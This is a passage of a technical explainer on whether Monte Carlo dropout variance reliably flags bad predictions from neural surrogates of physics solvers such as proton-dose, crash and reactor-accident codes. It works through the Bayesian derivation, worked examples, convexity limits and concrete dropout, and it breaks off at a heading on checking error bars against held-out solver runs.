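# Can Monte Carlo dropout flag unreliable predictions of neural surrogates for physical simulators?

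## Learned surrogates and how dropout gives them an error bar

Monte Carlo dropout puts an error bar on the output of a neural network. The user runs the network on the same input many times, each time with different randomly chosen internal units switched off, and takes the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. Engineers and physicists apply it to surrogates, which are neural networks that approximate a slow physical simulator and run much faster. The simulator, or reference solver, is the trusted program that supplies the surrogate's training data and is later used to check its predictions.

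### From solver runs to a surrogate

A reference solver derives an outcome from physical laws, one small step at a time. In proton therapy the solver is a particle simulation, such as the TOPAS/Geant4 code, which follows single protons through the body from collision to collision and adds up the energy they leave behind. Pim and Pryer (2025), in *Surrogate Modelling of Proton Dose with Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Quantification*, approximate the dose $d$ in one small cell of tissue by an average over $N$ simulated protons:

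$$d(x) \approx \frac{e_1(x) + e_2(x) + \dots + e_N(x)}{N}$$

Here $x$ denotes the properties of the beam and the tissue, and $e_n(x)$ is the total energy that proton $n$ leaves in the cell over all its collisions there. Physicists call such programs Monte Carlo codes. They share the name with Monte Carlo dropout only because both use random sampling.

A crash solver divides the structure into thousands of small elements and computes how each deforms over time. Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, used the open-source solver OpenRadioss to simulate a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The model has 13,882 mesh points, and each run saves the results at 101 moments and takes about 15 minutes on a desktop workstation. Simulating a full vehicle can take thousands of processor-hours.

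Run times like these become a problem when a task needs the solver many times. Treatment planners call their dose engine thousands of times for one plan. Some reactor safety analyses need tens of thousands of accident histories (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026, *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*). A surrogate makes such numbers feasible. Industry has taken up surrogates too. On 3 December 2026, the French AI company Mistral presented one for car crashes (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*). Mistral describes it as an early preview that predicts in seconds how a vehicle deforms in a frontal impact.

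To build a surrogate, one runs the solver at a spread of inputs and stores each input $x_i$ with its result $y_i$. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so as to make the average squared difference small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert f_\theta(x_i) - y_i\rVert^2$$

Chavare, who used a relative version of this loss, ran 90 crash simulations with different thicknesses of two steel parts. Of these, 85 were used for training and the other five were held out, meaning they were used only for checking. Jeong and colleagues had 11,000 runs of one type of reactor accident from MAAP, a standard severe-accident code, and held out 1,100.

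### Why a wrong output looks like a right one

The loss compares the network with the solver only at the training inputs, but the network returns a complete and plausible result for any input. NVIDIA's PhysicsNeMo documentation page *Uncertainty Quantification* gives the example of a model that learned air pressure on one style of car body. On a different body style its error is much larger, yet the output "looks no different from an accurate prediction". The error can also vary within one output. For example, a flow surrogate may be accurate upstream of an object and poor in the wake behind it. Users can test whether a prediction satisfies the governing equations. A large violation marks the prediction as suspect, but a small one does not establish that it is right.

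A surrogate that is accurate on average can also fail badly on individual cases. Jeong and colleagues scored each held-out accident scenario by $R^2$, which equals 1 for perfect agreement with the solver and falls below 0 when a flat line at the solver's average value would have been more accurate. The median was 0.947, but about 3.8% of the scenarios scored below 0. A user with only the surrogate's curves could not have identified them this way, because computing $R^2$ requires the solver's output.

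In some calculations such an error can hurt people. In proton therapy, an error of a few millimetres in the predicted depth of the dose can leave part of a tumour undertreated or put a high dose into a healthy organ. In reactor safety, a surrogate that underestimates the core temperature overstates the margin before fuel damage, and operators who rely on it may act too late. In crash design, a surrogate that underestimates intrusion, the distance the structure moves in towards the occupants, can make a dangerous design look safe.

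### Dropout during training and after it

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting, in which a large network fits its training examples closely but does badly on new ones. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) left out each hidden unit with probability 0.5 every time they presented a training example, so that no unit could rely on particular other units being present. Each presentation in effect trains a different, thinner network, and all these networks share their weights. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best comparable network without dropout made 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers, combined with a limit on the size of the weights, reduced this to about 130, and also leaving out a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110.

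The dropout rate is the probability of switching a unit off. Some papers write $p$ for its complement, the keep rate. After training, Hinton and colleagues switched dropout off and halved the outgoing weights, since twice as many units were now active. They found that a single pass through this full network did about as well as an average over many thinned networks. A single pass with dropout off is still the usual practice, and it gives one output per input with no error bar.

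Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on. Their justification is Bayesian: they read the thinned networks as samples from an approximate probability distribution over the weights. The procedure itself needs none of that theory:

1. Train the surrogate with dropout, then freeze its weights.
2. For the input $x$ of interest, draw a random mask. Each unit in a dropout layer gets a 0 with probability equal to the dropout rate and a 1 otherwise.
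3. Run the network with the masked units set to zero and store the output $f_1(x)$.
4. Draw a fresh mask and run again, until there are $T$ outputs $f_1(x), \dots, f_T(x)$.
5. Take their mean as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty:

$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad \hat\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f_t(x)-\hat\mu(x)\big)^2$$

The second quantity is the dropout variance, and its square root is the dropout standard deviation. If the surrogate predicts a whole field, such as the dose in every cell, applying the formulas to each point separately gives a map of error bars.

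Suppose five passes of a crash surrogate predict peak displacements of 178, 181, 176, 183 and 182 mm for a point on the bumper. The mean is 180 mm. The squared deviations from it are 4, 1, 16, 9 and 4, which sum to 34, so the variance is 34/4 = 8.5 mm² and the standard deviation is about 2.9 mm. Chavare uses an error bar of two standard deviations either side of the mean, which here runs from about 174 to 186 mm.

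The variance formulas differ a little between papers. Chavare divides by $T$ instead of $T-1$, which with his 50 passes makes the variance 2% smaller. Gal and Ghahramani add a constant for noise in the data, the inverse of a precision parameter $\tau$. Neither Chavare nor Pim and Pryer include it.

Monte Carlo dropout is practical because it needs only one trained network, works on existing networks that already use dropout, and can run its passes in parallel. However, deep-learning software automatically turns dropout off when a network goes into evaluation mode, and a user who forgets to turn it back on gets $T$ identical outputs and a standard deviation of zero. NVIDIA warns that no error message appears.

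The dropout rate also affects the width of the error bars, since a rate near zero makes all the passes agree, even when they are wrong. A variant called concrete dropout learns each layer's rate during training, so nobody has to choose it.

### How many passes

The dropout variance is itself an estimate from a finite sample, and a fairly noisy one. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, state its sampling error in terms of $\mu_2$ and $\mu_4$, the true second and fourth central moments of the outputs:

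$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat\sigma^2\big] = \frac{1}{T}\left(\mu_4 - \frac{T-3}{T-1}\,\mu_2^2\right)$$

For a Gaussian distribution $\mu_4 = 3\mu_2^2$, and the expression reduces to $2\mu_2^2/(T-1)$. The relative error of the variance is therefore about $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$, which is 32% at 20 passes, 20% at 50 and 10% at 200. Reducing it to 5% takes about 800 passes. The relative error of the standard deviation is roughly half as large. Heavy-tailed outputs increase these errors because they raise $\mu_4$, while outputs that fall into two equal clumps reduce them.

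The mean settles in fewer passes than the variance. Its sampling error is the dropout standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so at 20 passes it is 22% of the width of the error bar. Pim and Pryer (2025) also found, in their work on dose curves, that the mean stabilised after relatively few passes and the variance took longer.

The number of dropout passes used in practice varies widely. NVIDIA suggests 20 to 30, Chavare took 50, and Pim and Pryer took 1,000 for dose curves and 100,000 for a network that predicts a single number, the depth the protons reach. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 and found no significant change with 50 or 500, though it dealt with classification, where the network picks a category instead of predicting a physical quantity. Twenty passes are probably enough for a rough map of where a surrogate is unsure, but they are less reliable for deciding whether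 to reject a prediction. If the true dropout standard deviation is 10% below the rejection threshold, a 20-pass estimate will exceed the threshold by chance in roughly one case in five.

On meshes with millions of points, even 20 passes take substantial computation. The January 2026 paper proposes reducing it with multilevel sampling, which combines many small batches of passes with a few larger ones and shares masks between them. By the paper's own formulas, this saving is doubtful. Small batches already give unbiased estimates, so the larger ones have no bias to correct and only add noise. With the paper's batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and a budget of 1,000 passes, even the best split leaves the mean with nearly six times the sampling variance of a plain average over 1,000 passes.

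Running more passes makes the estimated spread of the sampled networks' predictions more precise, but it does not bring that spread closer to the surrogate's actual error.

### Model error, solver noise and uncertain inputs

Epistemic uncertainty, the kind that dropout variance is meant to capture, comes from limited knowledge and would shrink with more training data. A surrogate's knowledge is limited by the number of solver runs it was trained on and the inputs they cover. Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*, stress that the surrogate introduces this uncertainty and that running the full code instead removes it. They trace it to gaps in the training data, extrapolation beyond the data, a badly chosen network, the randomness of training and noise in the data. They also observe that most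 earlier nuclear studies that used surrogates to analyse a physical code's uncertainty left out the surrogate's own uncertainty.

Random noise in the solver's output is a separate matter. A particle simulation with $N$ protons gives a slightly different dose each time it runs with new random numbers. The noise variance falls as $1/N$, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many protons. Adding a training simulation at a different input does not reduce the noise in an existing one.

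Many solvers have no such noise. A steady-flow solver given the same geometry twice returns the same field, so the whole gap between surrogate and solver is model error. Some networks have an extra output for the noise level, and NVIDIA points out that on deterministic data this output has no noise to learn. It instead absorbs whatever mismatch the network's mean prediction cannot remove, so it shows where the surrogate is structurally wrong. Dropout can miss this model error. If the solver puts the bumper displacement in the example above at 195 mm, the prediction is 15 mm short, about five dropout standard deviations, and noise in the data cannot explain the difference. All five sampled networks were wrong in the same direction, and their spread does not reflect a bias they share.

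Uncertain inputs add a third source. A clinician does not know the density of a patient's tissue exactly, nor the beam energy. Pim and Pryer (in the 2025 paper) draw the inputs from a probability distribution and split the total variance of the output in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\text{mask}}(f \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{mask}}[f \mid x]\big)$$

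The first term is the dropout variance averaged over the possible inputs. The second is the variation that the inputs cause, which would remain even with a perfect surrogate because the reference solver's output would vary too. A large total variance may therefore come mostly from the patient's inputs and very little from the surrogate. Judging whether the surrogate is wrong at a given input requires the dropout variance at that input, without the input term.

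### Other ways to get an error bar

Monte Carlo dropout is usually compared with three other methods. A deep ensemble, as described in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights, and their disagreement serves as the uncertainty. Each network needs its own full training run. A Gaussian process is a statistical model of an unknown function that assumes nearby inputs give similar outputs. It returns a mean and a variance, and the variance grows with distance from the training data. A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution, so its prediction is also a distribution. The exact calculation is intractable, so practitioners approximate it.

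Gaussian processes differ most from dropout in how their uncertainty depends on distance from the training data. The formulas for the dropout error bar and the spread of an ensemble do not include the training inputs, so either can stay narrow on an input far from anything in the training set.

### The four outcomes of a flag

An error bar on a surrogate's prediction helps the user decide whether to use the prediction or run the reference solver. A flag is a rule that marks a prediction as untrusted when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The user also has to set a tolerance beyond which a prediction counts as bad, such as an error of more than 10 mm in intrusion. There are then four possible outcomes, because a good or bad prediction can be either flagged or not flagged.

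| | Uncertainty above the threshold | Uncertainty below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction outside tolerance** | Catch: the solver's answer replaces the bad one | Miss: the bad answer goes into use |
| **Prediction within tolerance** | False alarm: one unnecessary solver run | Rightly silent: a good answer goes into use at once |

A miss is much worse than a false alarm. A false alarm on the bumper beam wastes 15 minutes of computing, while a miss puts a wrong number with a small error bar into a treatment plan or a crash assessment. That may be worse than having no error bar, because a small one gives the user a reason not to check.

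Jeong and colleagues show that avoiding misses can mean sending many acceptable predictions back to the solver. Their flag measures each predicted accident's distance from the training data and does not use dropout. On 550 held-out scenarios, it accepted about 37% of predictions, none with an $R^2$ below zero, and sent the other 63% back to the solver, MAAP. If failures were as common among these 550 scenarios as among all 1,100 held-out scenarios, the flag sent back roughly fifteen acceptable predictions for every failed one.

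Lowering the uncertainty threshold leaves fewer bad predictions unflagged, and a threshold of zero flags everything. The number of extra solver runs this requires depends on whether bad predictions have larger uncertainties than good ones. If they do, a moderate threshold catches most of the bad predictions and keeps most of the surrogate's speed. Otherwise, flagging is no better than choosing cases at random, and the only way to avoid missing any bad predictions is to run the solver every time.

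## What theory says dropout variance measures

The usual argument that bad predictions should have larger dropout variance is Bayesian. If the spread of the sampled networks approximated the uncertainty about the weights that remains after training on the solver runs, the error bar would be wide where those runs leave the answer uncertain and narrow where they determine it. A calculation with two weights shows that the dropout error bar can fail in both cases.

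### The Bayesian argument

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior $p(\omega)$, a probability distribution over the network's weights $\omega$ that holds before any training. The training runs $(X, Y)$ turn it into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that reproduce the solver's outputs:

$$p(\omega \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \omega)\, p(\omega)$$

The prediction at a new input is the network's output averaged over the posterior distribution of its weights, and the spread of the outputs under that distribution is the epistemic uncertainty. The posterior of a neural network is intractable, so variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$, the member of a chosen family that is closest to it. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide.

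Gal and Ghahramani chose a family that reproduces dropout. With $p_i$ as the dropout rate in layer $i$, the random weights of that layer are

$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p_i \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p_i \end{cases}$$

Here $M_i$ is the matrix that training adjusts. Setting $z_{ij}$ to zero removes every weight that leads out of unit $j$, which is the same as switching the unit off. Bringing $q$ as close as possible to the posterior means minimising

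$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y\mid X,\omega)\,d\omega + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\Vert\,p(\omega)\big)$$

The integral measures how badly the sampled networks fit the data. With Gaussian noise of precision $\tau$ (one over its variance) it is a squared error averaged over masks, and drawing one random mask per training example estimates it without bias. Dropout training does precisely that. The KL term measures the distance from the prior. For a Gaussian prior it reduces approximately to a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Dividing by $\tau N$, where $N$ is the number of training runs, and leaving out a similar penalty on the bias terms gives

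$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert y_n - f(x_n,\hat\omega_n)\rVert^2 + \sum_i \frac{(1-p_i)\,l^2}{2\tau N}\lVert M_i\rVert^2$$

The length-scale $l$ is part of the prior, and a short one favours functions that vary rapidly. The formula describes ordinary dropout training with weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. On this reading, training this way already fits $q$, the distribution that the dropout passes sample.

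The equivalence holds only if dropout precedes every weight layer, the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, and the weight decay satisfies $\lambda = (1-p)\,l^2/(2\tau N)$. Many surrogates use dropout before only some layers, and a deterministic solver has no such noise. Going from 100 training runs to 200 without halving $\lambda$ doubles $l^2/\tau$, which in effect changes the model.

The exact KL term is infinite because a dropout weight takes one of two fixed values while the prior is continuous. In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani replace each fixed value with a very narrow Gaussian and use an approximation that holds when there are many hidden units. The divergence still grows without limit as the Gaussians narrow, but the growing part does not depend on $M_i$, so they fix the width near the limit of a computer's numerical precision and treat that part as a constant. This is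 harmless for training the weights, but less so for comparing dropout rates or length-scales.

In the derivation, the dropout rate is part of $q$, so users should choose it to bring $q$ close to the posterior, but few do. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) presents dropout as a numerical approximation to the Bayesian answer, but uses a rate of 12.5% because it gave the best accuracy in a grid search. A rate that does not depend on the simulator runs acts as a prior assumption. Anderson, Spears and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Uncertainties from Deep Neural Network Surrogates of Large-Scale Numerical Simulations*, therefore treat the keep rate of their fusion surrogate as part of the prior. They warn that such user-chosen settings determine the size of the error bars and have no intuitive meaning.

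### Two weights by hand

Take a surrogate with no hidden layer, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. Apply dropout to the inputs and divide the surviving ones by $1-p$, as standard software does to keep the average output unchanged:

$$f = \sum_i w_i x_i \frac{z_i}{1-p}$$

Each $z_i$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which the division turns into $p/(1-p)$. The masks are independent, so the variances add:

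$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

With $p = 0.05$ the factor in front is 0.0526.

| Weights | Input | Prediction | Dropout standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.32 |
| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.46 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.65 |
| (2, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 | 0.92 |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.32 |

In this network, dropout variance measures how much the output depends on a few large terms. At the input (1, 1), both sets of weights predict 2, but the weights (2, 0) have the wider error bar because the whole prediction depends on one input and disappears when a mask removes it. Doubling the input doubles both standard deviations, whether or not the larger input is harder to predict.

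The formula does not include the solver's answer. With weights (1, 1), the standard deviation is 0.32 whether the solver returns 2, which makes the prediction exactly right, or 3, which makes it wrong by about three standard deviations. About 90% of masks give 2.11, 9.5% give 1.05 and the rest give 0, so no mask gives 3.

### Distance from the training data

Training does link the variance to the data, but only at the training inputs. Averaged over masks, the squared error at one training run splits into two parts:

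$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mask}}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = (\mu - y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance over masks. Training therefore lowers both the error of the mean and the dropout variance at these inputs.

Suppose all 100 training runs used the input (1, 1) and the solver returned 2 each time. Dropout training without weight decay then sets both weights to 0.974. At (1, 1), the surrogate predicts 1.95 with a standard deviation of 0.32. The prediction is slightly too low because smaller weights also reduce the variance.

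At (1, −1), which is unlike anything in the training set, the surrogate predicts 0. The standard deviation is still 0.32, because the formula squares the inputs and the minus sign has no effect. But the training runs would be the same whether the solver computes $x_1 + x_2$ or $2x_1$. If it computes $2x_1$, the right answer is 2, more than six standard deviations from the prediction.

Exact Bayesian regression handles this case properly. With standard normal priors on the weights and a noise variance of 1, its standard deviation after the 100 runs is 0.10 at (1, 1) and 1.41 at (1, −1). The second value is the same as before training, because the runs contain no information about the difference between the two weights. A real surrogate can have this problem whenever its training runs vary two quantities together, such as the thicknesses of two steel parts, and a user later varies them separately.

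A surrogate's dropout variance may still grow on extreme inputs, because large inputs tend to produce large activations. That growth follows the size of the input, which matches distance from the training data only when the data lie near zero.

### Shared bias

The same split of the squared error explains how a prediction can be badly wrong and still have a small error bar. The term $(\mu - y)^2$ is the squared bias shared by all the sampled networks, while the dropout variance estimates only $\sigma^2$. With a squared-error loss and a fixed dropout rate, a narrower spread always lowers the loss, so training has no mechanism for widening the error bar at runs that the network fits badly.

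The sampled networks share a bias because they share one set of trained weights, one architecture and one set of solver runs. If the solver's output depends on a quantity that the surrogate does not receive as an input, none of the sampled networks can account for that dependence. If the network is too small to reproduce the steep fall in dose at the end of the protons' range, the sampled networks all smooth that edge in much the same way. In the two-weight example, no sampled network can represent a solver term such as $x_1x_2$, because each one is linear.

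Exact Bayesian inference would not remove this limitation. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, separate prediction error into model discrepancy, which arises when no setting of the parameters matches reality, and uncertainty within the model. A posterior over the weights covers only uncertainty within the model. Similarly, Caldeira and Nord note in *Deeply Uncertain* (2020) that their epistemic uncertainty leaves out how predictions would vary with another architecture, because they never changed their network's structure. They judged the omission negligible because their networks had ample capacity for a simple problem. That is much harder to assume for a surrogate of a crash or a turbulent flow.

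A different loss can tie the spread to the misfit. At each training step Anderson and colleagues run 100 passes, compute their mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$, and minimise

$$\frac{(y-\hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\hat\sigma^2$$

A narrow spread around a wrong mean now increases the loss, so training pushes the spread towards the size of the errors that remain on the training runs. Errors at inputs without a solver run still do not affect the spread.

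### More solver runs, same error bar

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as solver runs accumulate. Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper that dropout variance need not, and Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended his calculation. Their network is a sum of $K$ weights, each switched off with probability $p$. They fit it by squared error to $n$ observed values with average $\bar y$. All the weights converge to the same value, and

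$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \frac{K\,p\,(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2}$$

The formula for the dropout variance contains neither the number of observations $n$ nor their scatter, so the error bar is as wide after ten thousand observations as after ten if their average stays the same.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with $K = 500$ and observations averaging 10. It predicts a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at 0.5. Their trained networks gave 0.058 and 0.214 when the observations had a standard deviation of 1, and 0.076 and 0.249 when it was 10. The discrepancies probably arose because training left the weights slightly unequal, which raises the variance. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute them to sampling noise, but they used a million passes, which leave hardly any. The dropout rate had a far larger effect on the variance than the noise in the data.

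The formula also contains $\bar y^2$, so the error bar scales with the predicted value. A network of this kind that predicts a temperature of 300 kelvin has a standard deviation eleven times as large as one that predicts the same temperature as 27 °C. Adding a constant term to the output can remove the error bar. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained a deeper network with such a term on noisy data around a constant, all the weights went to zero, leaving only the constant term to make the prediction, and the dropout variance fell to zero. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when the outputs vary widely.

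Duplicating the training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged because the average loss stays the same. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, credit this observation to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer. This invariance is harmless for a deterministic solver, where a repeated run adds no information. But repeated runs of a particle simulation average out its noise and should narrow the error bar.

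These results assume a fixed dropout rate and a fixed weight decay. Letting the weight decay fall in proportion to $1/N$, as the Bayesian derivation requires, does not solve the problem, because Verdoja and Kyrki's formula does not involve weight decay. The dropout rate also has to fall, as defenders of the method argue. Gal develops this argument in *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, for linear regression with dropout as the approximating distribution $q$. He uses the variational objective to choose the dropout rate too. As the number of runs goes to infinity, the best rate goes to zero and $q$ collapses to a single point, just as the exact posterior does. Zero is the only optimum if every input has a non-zero mean square and the outputs correlate with the inputs.

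His result settles the limit but leaves open how quickly the error bar narrows. His objective can be solved by hand for a single weight when every input equals 1, the observations average 1 and the noise variance is 1. The best dropout rate is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(N^2/(2N+2)\big)}$$

With the optimised dropout rate, the standard deviation is 0.09 after 10 runs and 0.008 after 20, compared with 0.30 and 0.22 for the exact posterior. The exact error bar narrows roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the dropout one narrows exponentially. Without optimisation the dropout error bar never shrinks, so optimising the rate here makes it shrink far too fast instead. Wide networks spread the signal over many weights, and their best rates fall much more slowly.

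Other Bayesian approximations for neural networks can also go wrong here. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) found that epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large models, and sometimes when training data were scarce, the opposite of what theory predicts.

### Gaps between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues prove that $\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]$ is a convex function of $x$ for fully connected networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and no dropout on the inputs. A ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,a)$ for an incoming value $a$. On the line between any two inputs, the variance therefore never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Suppose a crash team has simulated thin steel and thick steel and nothing in between. The error bar should widen in the gap, but in these networks it cannot be wider there than at both ends.

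The proof is short. The output is $\sum_i w_i \max(0, a_i(x)) + b$, where each $a_i(x)$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Only the output weights $w_i$ are random, and they are independent, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Each squared term is convex in $x$, so the variance, a sum of these terms with non-negative coefficients, is also convex. If the dropout standard deviation is 2 mm for the thin steel and 3 mm for the thick steel, the variance halfway between them is at most $(4+9)/2 = 6.5$ mm², and the standard deviation is at most about 2.5 mm, however wrong the prediction is there. A better optimiser or a different prior doesn't change this bound, because the proof uses only the form of the dropout distribution.

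Foong and colleagues prove a weaker bound when the inputs are dropped too. For any set of points that surrounds the origin, the variance at the origin is no larger than the largest variance among those points.

A convex variance is not an error in itself, since exact Bayesian linear regression has one too. Foong and colleagues therefore compared dropout with near-exact posteriors for the same one-hidden-layer networks, and found that the near-exact posteriors did widen between the clusters. They concede that the problem matters most with few input variables, where a new case is likely to fall between old ones. This applies to surrogates with a handful of design parameters.

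In principle, deeper dropout networks avoid this restriction and can represent error bars of any continuous shape. For any continuous function $g$ and any continuous non-negative function $h$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a ReLU network with two hidden layers and dropout whose mean stays within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ and whose variance stays within $\varepsilon$ of $h$ over the whole set. This holds for every dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1.

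The theorem fails at any depth if dropout is also applied to the inputs, because the variance then cannot be small at both of two points with clearly different means. With a single input, for example, a fraction $p$ of the passes replace it with zero, so their outputs do not depend on the input and cannot match both means.

The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Foong and colleagues found that ordinary training does not reach them, and their deeper networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten between clusters. Even when they started from weights that gave a suitably wide error bar in the gap, further training removed it, which suggests that the training objective is part of the cause. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, also found that the dropout variance of networks with two hidden layers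 was nearly constant across gaps.

### Is it Bayesian?

Le Folgoc and colleagues go further and call the method essentially non-Bayesian. Their benchmark curve is a weighted sum of ten fixed bumps, with the weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution and noise of known size, so the exact posterior has a formula. Dropout on ten weights gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible curves. None of them is the true curve, so the dropout distribution gives the true curve zero probability, and the distribution's KL divergence from the exact posterior is infinite. The Gaussian approximations they fitted to the same problem had divergences between about 0.8 and 4.2.

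The zero probability is a weak objection by itself. Any finite collection of networks, including a deep ensemble, misses the exact truth, and a user needs a spread of the right size more than an exact match. The position of the points is a more serious problem. They sit at the trained weights and at copies of them with some entries set to zero, and the data do not affect which entries those are.

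The two-weight surrogate was trained on a hundred solver runs at input (1, 1), all of which returned 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit these runs perfectly, so the exact posterior stretches along that line. Dropout never samples (2, 0) or (0, 2), which lie on the line, but about one pass in ten uses weights close to (1, 0) or (0, 1), which predict about 1 at (1, 1) instead of 2.

Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another reading, in which dropout changes the Bayesian model. Each weight gets an on-off switch whose prior probability of being off is the dropout rate. The method fits a single best value for each weight and draws the switches from their prior, without updating them on the data.

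Gal had already proposed a version of this reading as a defence. In *Deep Insights* he replaces the Gaussian prior with a "spike and slab" prior, under which each row of weights is exactly zero with some probability and Gaussian otherwise. After one further approximation, the best approximating distribution for this prior also sets rows to zero at random, much as dropout does, except that the probability of zeroing a row depends on the size of its fitted weights and hence on the data. Gal regards the usual search over dropout rates as a partial imitation of this. He could not turn the exact scheme into a practical algorithm because the probabilities were numerically unstable.

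He also answers the objection that the KL divergence is infinite. Computers store weights as a finite set of numbers, and a prior defined on that set gives a finite KL term that depends on the weights and the dropout rate in the same way.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Gal allows that the dropout rate may be a parameter of the model instead of something to fit, and Le Folgoc and colleagues regard it as part of a changed prior. They differ over whether to call the result a posterior when the data never update the masks. Either way, the Bayesian derivation does not guarantee that a surrogate's error bar has the right width.

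### Learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) argue in *Concrete Dropout* that with a fixed dropout rate $p$, a network can reduce its dropout variance only by shrinking its weights, but it needs those weights to fit the data. Learning $p$ instead requires something to keep it from falling to zero and a way to compute gradients with respect to it.

The reason comes from the KL term. For a layer with $K$ input units and dropout rate $p$, its contribution to the loss is

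$$\frac{l^2(1-p)}{2N}\lVert M\rVert^2 - \frac{K}{N}H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Ordinary dropout training omits the entropy $H(p)$ because it is constant when the rate $p$ is fixed. When the rate is learned, this term pulls it towards one half, where the entropy is largest, while the squared error pulls it down because random masks disturb the fit. The pull towards one half is proportional to $K/N$, so wide layers keep high rates and more training data push the rates towards zero.

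The gradient is the harder part, because a mask of zeros and ones jumps instead of changing smoothly with $p$. Concrete dropout replaces it with a relaxed mask. For each unit it draws a random number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big[\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right)$$

It then multiplies the unit by $1-\tilde z$. The sigmoid function maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the temperature $t$ controls how sharply it switches between them. Gal sets $t = 0.1$ in his thesis. With $p = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a $\tilde z$ of almost 0, which keeps the unit, and a draw of 0.95 gives 0.999, which drops it. Only draws close to 0.9 give values in between. The formula is smooth in $p$, so the usual training algorithm can adjust $p$.

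On noisy data from a straight line, with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, the learned dropout rates fell from about 0.5 with 10 data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. The epistemic uncertainty also fell, which answers the objection about accumulating data, at least as to the direction of the change. On a set of standard regression benchmarks, the learned rate for the input layer always dropped to nearly zero. That fits Foong and colleagues' proof that dropping inputs limits the error bars a network can represent.

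The dropout rate with the best variational objective does not always give the best predictions. In one experiment in Gal's thesis, the objective was better at a rate of 0.5 than without dropout, although the network without dropout gave better predictions on test data.

Concrete dropout leaves most of the earlier limitations in place. It learns one rate per layer and applies it to every input. In the two-weight surrogate, raising the rate from 0.05 to 0.10 with the weights unchanged multiplies every standard deviation by 1.45, so a flag that sends the most uncertain tenth of predictions back to the solver picks the same ones. In deeper networks the ranking can change, but nothing in the loss makes it match the ranking of the surrogate's errors relative to the solver. The convexity theorem holds for any rate, learned or fixed. Shared bias also remains, because the relaxed masks still act on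 one set of trained weights.

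## How an error bar is checked against a reference solver

The Bayesian derivation does not guarantee that a dropout error bar has the right width, so users have to check it by comparing the surrogate's dropout predictions with held-out solver runs, point by point. An error bar can score very well on one metric and fail another.

### Choosing the held-out runs

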